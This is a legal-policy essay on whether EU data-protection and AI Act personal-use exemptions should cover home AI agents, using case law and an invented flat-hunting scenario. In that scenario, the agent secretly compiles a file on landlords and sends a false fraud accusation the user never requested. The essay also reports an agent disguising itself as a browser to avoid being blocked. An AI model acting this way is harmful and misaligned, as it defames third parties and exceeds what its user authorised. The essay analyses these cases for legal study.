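# Personal-use exemptions when personal AI agents act on third parties

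## Household exemptions and the personal agents they now cover

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the European Union's main law on how organisations and people may handle information about others. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds rules for those who make and use AI systems. Both laws largely exempt private individuals who act for their own purposes. Someone who keeps an address book, writes a diary about the neighbours or asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has none of the duties a company would have. Since late 2025, people have also been running AI agents at home. These programs write to strangers, pay them, bargain with them and collect information about them. The wording that may exempt their users from data protection law dates from 1995.

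### Personal agents

A personal agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, for one private person, the user. A supplier is anyone who makes or provides the model, the agent software or a service the agent depends on. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect.

EU law has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the term "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models still apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies, describes the features that distinguish an agent. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order, uses outside tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and carries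 out the intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one. It takes actions that affect the world, such as sending an email or making a payment, then checks the result and adjusts its plan. The guide treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It also distinguishes the model from the system built around it, because two different companies may supply them and have different duties.

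One instruction to an agent can set off many acts. *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes an employee who tells an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent opens calendars, queries other systems and writes to the clients, with no human decision at any individual step. At home, a user might ask an agent to get a plumber for Thursday. The agent searches, reads reviews, writes to five plumbers the user doesn't know, compares the replies, books one and pays the call-out fee. The user makes only the initial decision and writes none of the messages.

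OpenClaw is the best-known personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025 under another name, and it spread quickly in early 2026. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star software to bookmark it or show they like it. A non-profit foundation now develops OpenClaw, and anyone may download, run and change the code for free. According to its documentation, the core of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a program that runs on the user's machine and connects chat apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram to an AI model. The user can send the agent instructions by chat message from anywhere. The agent can also work on a schedule and use the camera of a paired phone.

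A typical installation needs little equipment. freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists a computer that stays on, an access key for Anthropic's AI models, and WhatsApp on the user's phone, to which the agent connects as a linked device. Other people therefore receive the agent's WhatsApp messages from the user's own account. In January 2026 one of the project's maintainers still warned people who could not use a command line not to use OpenClaw. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, is simpler to set up, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), so likely users now include people without technical training.

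OpenClaw is normally a locally run agent, meaning that its software runs on the user's own machine, but the model can run elsewhere. The model's location affects who besides the user can see or stop what the agent does. A fully hosted assistant runs both software and model on a company's servers, and the company can log each act, refuse a request or close the account. In the usual OpenClaw installation, the local software connects to a company's model over the internet. The model's supplier receives whatever text the software sends it and can refuse to answer or cancel the key. By default, the software sends the foundation that supplies it no usage data beyond a version check, which the user can switch off.

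The model can also run at home. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and OpenClaw works with model services on the user's own machine. ClawBeat's *Ditch the data center* (2026) lists an October article in the consumer magazine Tom's Guide about replacing a cloud chatbot with a free agent on a home PC. With this arrangement, no supplier of the model or the agent software can watch the agent or stop it. A messaging service still carries the messages and a bank still makes the payments, but each handles only its own part of the agent's activity.

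### The GDPR's household exemption

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, "wholly or partly by automated means" (*CHAPTER I General provisions*). Nearly everything an agent does with a name or an address meets that description. Most of the duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The controller seems harder to identify when an agent picks its own steps, and *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, counts this among the first difficulties. Spain's data protection authority treats an agent as a technical means, so responsibility stays with whoever deploys it and determines its purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. By that reasoning, the user would be the controller of a home agent's processing,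 if the GDPR applied to the user at all.

The GDPR often does not apply to what people do with others' data in their private lives. Article 2(2)(c), known as the household exemption, excludes processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or an authority. An exempt person needs no legal ground for keeping data about others and need not tell them about it. Those others have no GDPR right against that person to see the data, correct them or have them deleted.

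The legislators explained the rule in recital 18, part of the preamble that guides courts in reading the articles. It ties the exemption to activity with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity", such as "correspondence and the holding of addresses, or social networking and online activity" in a private context. The regulation still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means for processing personal data" for private purposes, a processor being someone who handles data on a controller's behalf. So a person who gossips about a colleague on a social network may be exempt, but the company that runs the network is not. The provision on controllers and processors goes back to the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national data protection authorities at the time. *Home is where the heart is* (van de Sloot, 2023), a history of the exemption, reports that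 the Working Party had repeatedly insisted that a citizen's exemption should not affect anyone else's legal position.

While the GDPR was being drafted, the Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to widen the household exemption by deleting the word "exclusively", while the European Parliament wanted it narrow. Van Alsenoy (2016) recounts in *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* that the compromise left the article unchanged from the 1995 directive and put the changes in the recital.

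Another dropped proposal matters for agents that handle money. The Commission wanted to exempt only activity without "gainful interest". The Working Party objected that people sell unwanted birthday presents online, which is ordinarily a private activity, and the condition was dropped. Paying or haggling for a user does not by itself take an agent outside the exemption. The boundary between household and commercial activity was already uncertain before agents existed. Van de Sloot notes that the Working Party never settled whether a smart refrigerator ordering milk by itself counts as a household activity or a partly commercial one.

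Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *What is the household exemption?* that the exemption covers data an individual keeps for personal, family, household or recreational purposes, provided the individual does not use the data in connection with a profession or business or make them public. The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption even more narrowly where an activity extends beyond the private setting. The Dutch authority has warned people against using open-source agents such as OpenClaw, and PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* reports that it considers both organisations and individual users responsible for complying with the GDPR. Individuals have this responsibility only when the household exemption does not apply.

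### The AI Act's personal-use exemption

The AI Act places some of its duties on deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a deployer, in point 4, as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except where the use takes place "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. A person who installs OpenClaw, chooses its model and grants it access to a bank account fits that description better than the customer of a hosted chatbot does. Only the exception for personal activity keeps such a person from being a deployer.

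Article 2(10) exempts the same people a second time. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the Act does not apply to the "obligations of deployers who are natural persons" and who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". Read strictly, this exempts people who were never deployers from deployers' duties. The only visible difference is the word "purely", which might matter to a freelancer whose agent handles both the family's shopping and the invoices. Together the two provisions make up the AI Act's personal-use exemption, which covers only users. Companies that provide agents keep their own duties, which since August 2026 have included transparency rules for systems meant to interact with people.

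The European Commission's *Recital 13* repeats the definition of a deployer and adds that the use of an AI system, depending on its type, "may affect persons other than the deployer", but it attaches no duty to this statement. In July 2026, when OpenClaw had been in wide use for half a year, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act's Articles 2 and 3 but left both exempting provisions unchanged.

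### Why lawmakers exempted households

Early data protection law had no household exemption and hardly needed one, because automated processing was largely in the hands of big companies and government agencies when the Council of Europe adopted its data protection convention in 1981. By the end of the decade, private citizens had computers and email, and in 1990 the European Commission included an exemption for them in its first proposal for the Data Protection Directive. Van de Sloot finds two reasons for this in the Commission's papers. First, household activity was part of the private life that human rights law protects, so a law meant to strengthen privacy ought not to intrude on it. Second, the Commission thought an invasion of privacy was "unlikely to occur" when people used data only for private purposes.

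Concerns about proportionality and enforcement became prominent later. In 2013 the Working Party considered applying the law to all private processing, perhaps with lighter duties. It saw merit in the idea but preferred to keep the exemption because it feared overburdening citizens and having a public authority look into their private dealings. It also doubted that regulators could police private affairs in practice.

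These reasons rest on the assumption that private acts are few and slow, and that the person who benefits from them also performs them. The Commission's original example was an electronic diary, and the drafters later added a personal address file and correspondence. A person does this work one entry or one letter at a time and tires of it, so few other people were affected even though no rule limited the number.

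The Working Party itself had begun to doubt part of this by 2013. It wrote that citizens' processing used to be very limited in amount, sensitivity and likely effect, but that one click could now spread private data to an indefinite number of people. Van de Sloot concludes that neither of the original reasons is as strong as it once was. The Working Party and Van de Sloot were both worried mainly about publication. Agents give another reason for doubt, because an agent can disturb many people without publishing anything. It can write sixty letters overnight, each to one recipient, and each is "correspondence" in the sense of recital 18, even if the user never reads any of it.

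Personal agents weaken one argument for the exemption, that private processing does little harm. They do not affect the argument from private life, and they probably strengthen the argument from enforcement, because the records an authority would need to inspect are on a home computer among the user's own messages and accounts.

Other legal systems treat personal use similarly. The California Consumer Privacy Act, a model for many later state laws in the United States, applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data volume, so a private person needs no exemption from it. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 excludes data that an individual processes for a personal or domestic purpose. The United Kingdom kept the European rule almost word for word after it left the European Union. The basic test in these laws does not depend on how many people the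 individual's activity affects or whether the individual carried it out in person.

### The flat-hunting example

In an invented case that involves all of these rules, Ana is looking for a flat to live in. Her agent's software runs on her own computer and uses a company's model over the internet, though she could have run an open-weight model at home instead. Before going to bed, she gives the agent one instruction: find a two-room flat near her work, within her budget, and secure it.

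By morning the agent has messaged 60 landlords from Ana's account. To choose among them, it has compiled a file of their names, home addresses, tenants' reviews and newspaper reports of old court cases, all taken from public pages. It has paid a deposit on one flat and negotiated over the furniture and moving date with the outgoing tenant's AI agent. It has also falsely told one landlord that a competitor committed fraud, giving this as the reason Ana was no longer interested in the competitor's flat. Ana did not ask for the accusation or see it before it was sent, and she does not know that the file exists.

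Ana wants a home and has no business interest, so she is not a deployer under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, she can argue that the messages are correspondence and the file is just a large address book, and the landlords can answer with the court's narrow reading of the exemption. If Ana wins that argument, the landlord her agent accused cannot use the GDPR to make her hand over the file or correct it. That landlord may lose tenants because of the accusation, whereas most of the others have lost a minute or two reading a message.

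One option is to keep the exemption as it stands and let the landlords rely on ordinary law, such as defamation and contract. Another is to limit the exemption, so that Ana takes on some duties once her agent contacts other people, compiles data about them or deals with them. A third is to leave Ana exempt and place the duties on the suppliers of the model, the agent software and the services her agent depends on.

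## The case for keeping the exemption and relying on ordinary law

People who want to keep the household exemption as it stands can accept that Ana's agent has harmed at least one landlord and still argue that data protection law is the wrong remedy. They can argue that its duties suit organisations and would intrude on a home. They can also argue that the ordinary law between private people, including defamation and contract, already applies to Ana, whether she types a message herself or has software write it. That second point holds only if ordinary law covers what agents do.

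### Duties that do not fit a home

Without the exemption, Ana would have a controller's duties for her agent's file. She would normally have to tell the landlords about it within a month. If the file mentioned criminal convictions, Article 10 of the GDPR would forbid that part unless EU or national law specifically allowed it. To answer a landlord's request for access, she would have to search her own messages and notes, since the landlord's name might appear in a chat with her sister. Someone the user has good reason to fear could make the same request. For example, a tenant whose agent keeps a record of a landlord's threats would have to argue for an exception if the landlord asked to see it.

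Complying with the GDPR takes considerable work even for companies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, concern organisations that scrape websites (extract data from them automatically) to train AI models. They do not cover private individuals, but they indicate what the GDPR requires of a scraper without an exemption. The organisation should define precise criteria before it collects anything, leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out data it does not need, record when it collected the rest and check that they are accurate. If it relies on its own legitimate interest, it must also weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB accepts that telling each of them individually may prove impossible or take disproportionate effort.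 Someone who asks an agent to find her a two-room flat will do none of this, nor will she write the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

People can also misuse access requests. *Data Bytes 65* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ashurst, describes a person in Austria who signed up for a German company's newsletter, asked for access to their data 13 days later, and claimed €1,000 when the company refused. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2026 that a controller may refuse even a first request, but only if it proves that the person made it to manufacture a claim for damages. A private person who received such a request after a row with a neighbour would probably have to assemble that proof without the lawyers a company has.

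Data protection authorities must deal with every complaint they receive, so if households had duties under data protection law, neighbours, flatmates and former couples would take their quarrels to the authorities, which could investigate few of them properly. The burden would then fall on users who happen to have a persistent enemy, even if other users' agents did more damage.

Personal agents also give individuals some of the automation that companies already use on them. Letting agencies use software to screen applicants, and online shops use it to choose what each customer sees. According to Ashurst, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted saved time and mental effort among the benefits of an agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. Without the exemption, Ana would bear the cost of compliance for one search, while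 a letting agency can spread it over thousands of applicants. This is a good argument when a large organisation is on the other side, but it does little to justify what an agent does to another private person, such as a landlord who lets a single flat.

### Judging an activity by its purpose

The legal reading most favourable to Ana comes from a dispute about cameras. In August 2026, after Hamburg's data protection commissioner had announced a ban on Meta's smart glasses in public, the German law firm Noerr published *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. It argues that the household exemption depends on why someone processes data. The exemption's wording mentions neither place nor device. A person who films a holiday with smart glasses has the same purpose as one who films it with a phone, so the law should treat them alike. In Noerr's view, the Court of Justice's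 narrower reading should not govern mobile and occasional use, because it arose from a fixed camera that filmed a pavement continuously.

Noerr's argument extends easily to agents, though Noerr did not write about them. Ana would have had the same purpose if she had looked up five landlords herself and noted their names on paper. Under a test based only on purpose, neither the software nor the number of landlords would change the result.

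Noerr accepts, however, that the limits of a private purpose also depend on the scale and context of the processing and on how far it interferes with other people's rights. It assumes that the person does not publish the recordings, and it regards targeted recordings of individuals and indiscriminate filming as unacceptable with any device. It also argues that what counts as private should follow what society in 2026 regards as private. Ana has published nothing, but her agent targeted dozens of named people in one night and gathered reports of their old court cases. Most people would probably accept a tenant looking up a prospective landlord, but nobody has established whether they would accept a program that looks up every landlord in the district. The landlords could therefore use Noerr's criteria against her, so Noerr's reading protects her letters and her deposit more securely than her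 file on them.

### Messages

The false accusation is the clearest wrong in the example, and defamation law covers it even if only one person other than the victim receives it. In Germany, section 824 of the Civil Code gives a claim for damages against anyone who spreads an untrue factual assertion likely to endanger another person's credit or livelihood, if they knew or ought to have known that it was untrue. English law requires proof that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the victim's reputation, which is harder to show when only one person has read it. These laws do not settle whether a user ought to have known what an agent would write without the user seeing it.

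Ana does not know about the message, and the accused landlord will hear of it only if the recipient passes it on. In England, a defamation claim must normally be brought within one year of publication, whether or not the victim has found out, though a court can extend the limit.

Landlords who only received an enquiry have no claim, and few would want to bring one. Harassment law generally requires repetition. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, for example, applies to a course of conduct, which must involve at least two occasions when it is directed at one person. One message to each of 60 landlords does not meet that test, but an agent's hourly messages to the same landlord through the night could, if a reasonable person who knew what the user knew would have recognised them as harassment.

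Spam rules seem a better fit for bulk messages, but most apply only to marketing. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for automated calls and emails sent for direct marketing, and the US CAN-SPAM Act covers commercial email. In March 2026 the UK's data protection authority fined a company £100,000 for more than 260,000 unsolicited marketing calls, according to Ashurst. Ana isn't advertising anything. If her agent offered her old sofa to several hundred strangers, the message would look more like marketing, although the authorities have shown little interest in private sellers.

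American law is stricter about voice calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids anyone, not only businesses, from calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed or there is an emergency. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Recipients can claim $500 for each call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A user whose agent rang 60 landlords in a synthetic voice could in theory owe $30,000, though a landlord who prints a number in an advertisement has probably agreed to calls about the flat. Text messages to a chosen list of numbers mostly fall outside the Act, because in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the Act's definition of an automatic dialling system to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence.

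WhatsApp's terms forbid automated and bulk messaging, so the company could close Ana's account. The landlords can report her, but they cannot enforce the terms because they are not parties to her agreement with WhatsApp.

### Collecting data from websites

Most of the law on scraping protects website operators. A site's terms of use may forbid automated collection, and a user who has accepted them breaks a contract by using an agent to collect data from the site. For pages that don't require an account, the operator may struggle to prove that the user accepted the terms.

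In the European Union, the operator may also hold a database right. The Database Directive of 1996 lets whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database forbid the extraction of a substantial part of them. The Directive's exception for private purposes covers only non-electronic databases. But a lawful user may normally take a small part, such as sixty entries from a property site with thousands of listings. Repeated and systematic extraction of small parts can still infringe the right if it conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably harms the maker's interests.

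Anti-hacking laws give public pages little protection. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system without permission when the intruder gets past a security measure, and a public page has none. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites the federal appeals court's ruling in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that scraping public data is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute. The trial court still found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

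### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Agents often work inside a user's password-protected account. The user has agreed to this, but the site's owner may not have. The first American appeals court to consider such a case ruled in August 2026 on a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI startup.

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's machine and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Ana's setup is similar, with software on her own computer and a company's model running remotely.

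Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon that October, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use the string to signal that an agent was active, because that signal would have let Amazon block the agent. In a passage of its complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon alleged that Comet identified its agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome, so that the agent passed for a human customer.

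Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" of Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier described the question as close, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an agent's continued access may be unlawful once a website has prohibited it, even if the user has given permission.

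The order was on hold during the appeal and never took full effect. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, set it aside. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the statute's wording, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant as a tool, so it had to decide which person had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. Only the browser on the user's machine communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions, but the court held that these acts did not by themselves amount to access. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

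The older cases helped only partly. Facebook had successfully sued Power Ventures, a company that caused promotional messages to go out through users' accounts, but the judges had simply assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. Another court had found no access by a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant did more than that. Smith also relied on the rule that courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its customers might have been guilty of helping it, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* recounts that the Institute and the American Civil Liberties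 Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. Smith found this abstract and doubted how far customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon.

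The court decided only that, on these facts, Perplexity was not the one entering the site, so it did not decide whether a user's permission authorises an agent to enter against the owner's wishes. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray advise developers that the result might be different if the agent contacted a website from the company's own servers. Suppliers of hosted assistants can therefore rely on the ruling less than suppliers of locally run agents can.

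Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. If the accusation is true, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling, which applies only to the record before the court.

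That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse to shop saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised displays on its shopping pages, though some customers may see that as an advantage.

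The August ruling could also count against someone like Ana. If the agent is her tool and she is the one who enters the site, the site can accuse her of breaking its terms. American courts seem unlikely to treat her as a hacker, but the site can close her account or sue her for breach of contract. European courts are free to reason differently.

### The file on the landlords

A property site could use these rules against Ana, but the landlords in her file can't use any of them, because they own neither the website nor the database and have no contract with her. They could instead sue for invasion of privacy. In England, a claim for misuse of private information requires a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is hard to show for a name, an address or a tenant's review on a public page. A landlord would have a stronger claim over an old court case, because a conviction can become private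 with time. Courts elsewhere in Europe protect private life in similar ways. But Ana has shown the file to nobody, so even a landlord with a good argument would struggle to prove any harm.

Keeping a file on a third party is the act for which ordinary law offers no practical remedy. If the agent rejected a landlord because it confused two people with the same name, the landlord would not find out. Since the exemption also rules out a request to see the entry, the landlord has little basis for a lawsuit. The right of access in data protection law is partly an easy way for people to find out whether they have any other claim, and no other rule here replaces it.

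Defenders of the exemption can answer that Ana would have been free to reject the landlord because of a mistaken memory or a friend's gossip, and that no landlord has a right to have her as a tenant. This reply is fair while the file stays on her computer and is used for only one search. It is weaker if agents keep such files indefinitely or share them with one another, though sharing them might also take the activity outside the exemption.

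### Purchases and bargaining

Contract law dealt with transactions that no human reviews long before personal agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has enacted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to initiate actions or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or the resulting terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. The official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, much as the Ninth Circuit later treated the Assistant. The Act's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

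Section 10 of the Act covers errors, and in the situation most relevant to personal agents it protects the person dealing with the agent. Suppose a landlord chatting with Ana's agent types a monthly rent of 120 instead of 1,200. The landlord can escape the bargain if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and if the landlord promptly notifies Ana, returns anything received and has not benefited from it. Ana has no matching right if her own agent offers 2,100 for a flat advertised at 1,200, because the rule covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's agent. She must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other party knew or had reason to know of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

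That test is hard to apply when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered currency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The majority asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when he wrote it, found no knowledge of a mistake, and let the trades stand. A trading program follows price rules its programmer wrote, but a language model that haggles over furniture does not, so a court would have to look for the relevant knowledge elsewhere, perhaps in the user's instruction.

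The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, those actions count as the actions of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An offer of ten times the asking price would plausibly meet this test, but an offer slightly above Ana's budget would not, because the landlord cannot tell what her budget is.

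European courts have reached similar results without special legislation. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an automated declaration is attributable to the person who uses the computer to communicate, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient would understand it. A landlord who has accepted Ana's deposit can therefore probably hold her to whatever her agent agreed, subject to local formalities for leases. The outgoing tenant can do the same for the furniture and the moving date, even though both people were asleep when their agents settled the terms. If Ana's agent lied, for example about a cheaper offer elsewhere, the tenant may be able to cancel the deal for misrepresentation, but would first have to discover the lie.

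In this example, contract law thus serves third parties better than any other branch of ordinary law. It gives them a known person to claim against, and Ana cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. However, it does not protect them from an agent that bargains better than they do.

Consumer law does not fill that gap, because the main EU rules on unfair terms and misleading practices apply between a trader and a consumer. The CMA's guidance of March 2026 follows the same division. According to Ashurst's summary, the guidance makes businesses responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent, and treats an agent that pressures or misleads consumers as probably unlawful. Ana is not a business, so she owes the outgoing tenant none of a trader's duties, though a professional landlord and the company that sells her the agent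 may owe such duties to her as a consumer. When one private person's agent wears down another private person over the price of a sofa, only the general rules on fraud, threats and mistake apply.

### The cost of going to court

A right to sue is of little use when the case costs more than the harm. Simplified procedures for small disputes often exclude the claims at issue here. The European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border cases worth up to €5,000, does not cover defamation or violations of privacy. In England, the ordinary county courts cannot hear a defamation case unless both sides agree, so the accused landlord would normally have to go to the High Court. A complaint to a data protection authority is free, but the household exemption rules it out.

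Supporters of the exemption can reply that the expense of suing keeps out disputes that no public body should handle. A landlord who loses two minutes to an unwanted enquiry needs no remedy, but one who loses tenants to a false charge of fraud may have enough at stake to hire a lawyer. Taxpayers fund the authority that handles free complaints, and the accused household has to take the trouble to answer them. Messaging services and online shops can also suspend an account within hours, without a court. Where suing is too expensive, lawmakers can make it cheaper by setting fixed damages, such as the $500 for an unlawful robocall, which the recipient can claim without proving a loss. They could set similar sums for other acts by agents without changing the exemption.

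This answers the objection fairly well for trivial or serious harms. It works less well for moderate losses, such as a few hundred euros of lost rent after an agent wrongly cancels a viewing, and for small harms that add up. If 200 flat-hunters' agents each write to the same 60 landlords, every landlord gets 200 messages, which take nearly seven hours to read at two minutes each. No single user has done anything for which a court would award damages. Giving each landlord a right of access against each user would not reduce the number of messages either. Reducing it would take a limit on what one person's agent may send, or a duty on the companies that build agents and carry their messages.

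## The case for limiting the exemption when an agent reaches other people

The household exemption covers only "purely" personal activity, and people who would narrow it rely on that word. Ana's reason for wanting a flat is personal, but in one night her agent wrote to 60 strangers, compiled a file on them and accused one of fraud. They argue that an activity is no longer purely personal when it reaches other people on a scale only a machine can manage, whatever the user's purpose.

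Most of the support for this view comes from four judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) denied the exemption to individuals who had no commercial motive. None of the cases involved software that acts by itself, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy, and the analogy fits some of an agent's acts better than others.

### Four rulings of the Court of Justice

According to the CJEU's press release on *Lindqvist*, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, and in 1998 she made web pages at home to give them information. The pages also described 18 of her colleagues in a mildly humorous tone, with some of their names, telephone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist had not asked their permission. She took the pages down when she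 learned that some objected, but a Swedish court still fined her.

In Lindqvist, the CJEU held that the exemption covers only what people do in the course of their private or family life. Publishing data online, where they become "accessible to an indefinite number of people", clearly falls outside it, and Mrs Lindqvist's charitable and religious motives did not change that.

*Buivids* (2019) applied the same test to a video. Sergejs Buivids filmed officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement, then posted the recording on YouTube. He could not rely on the exemption because he had not restricted who could watch. The Court added that the separate rules protecting journalism might still cover him, although he was not a professional journalist, if his sole aim was to inform the public.

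František Ryneš fixed a camera to his family's house in the Czech Republic after unknown people had repeatedly attacked it and broken its windows. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, as Wired-Gov's *CJEU* (2014) recounts. It recorded onto a hard disk that only Ryneš could access, and new footage overwrote the old. He published none of it, but after another attack he gave a recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them challenged the surveillance, and the Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had broken the law.

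In *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), the CJEU read the exemption narrowly for two reasons. Data protection serves the fundamental right to private life, so exceptions to it may go no further than strictly necessary, and the legislators had chosen the word "purely". Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, quotes the resulting rule that surveillance covering a public space, "even partially", is "directed outwards from the private setting" and is not exempt. The Court also confirmed that letters and address books remain exempt even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives, but it did not explain why a letter to a stranger is not also directed outwards.

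*Jehovan todistajat* (2018) is the closest of the four to a personal agent. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland visited strangers' homes to preach and noted the residents' names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances for later visits, without the residents' knowledge or consent. Congregations divided the districts among the preachers and used their reports to compile a list of people who wanted no more visits.

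The Court held that door-to-door preaching extends beyond the private setting because it is by its nature addressed to people outside the preacher's own circle. It added that the preachers passed some of the data to their congregations, which made those data accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people. The religious community was a controller alongside its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never saw the notes.

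Under these cases, a court can look for publication to an indefinite audience, activity that reaches beyond the private setting, and a link to an outside organisation. Either unrestricted publication or continuous filming of a public space by a fixed camera is enough to end the exemption. The organisational link carries less weight because, in *Jehovan todistajat*, it supported a conclusion the Court had already drawn from the preaching.

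### Smart glasses

European authorities are now applying these tests to private individuals who wear cameras. They disagree about cases where someone collects data about strangers and keeps the data, which matters for agents.

The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted in October, settles the easier cases. A wearer who shares a video only with a relative or a friend is exempt, as is one who uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context. Someone who posts the video on a public account, or wears the glasses for professional or political purposes, takes on all the obligations of a controller. For everything else, the EDPB calls for reading the exemption narrowly and deciding case by case. The statement's examples do not include a wearer who films strangers and shows the recording to nobody.

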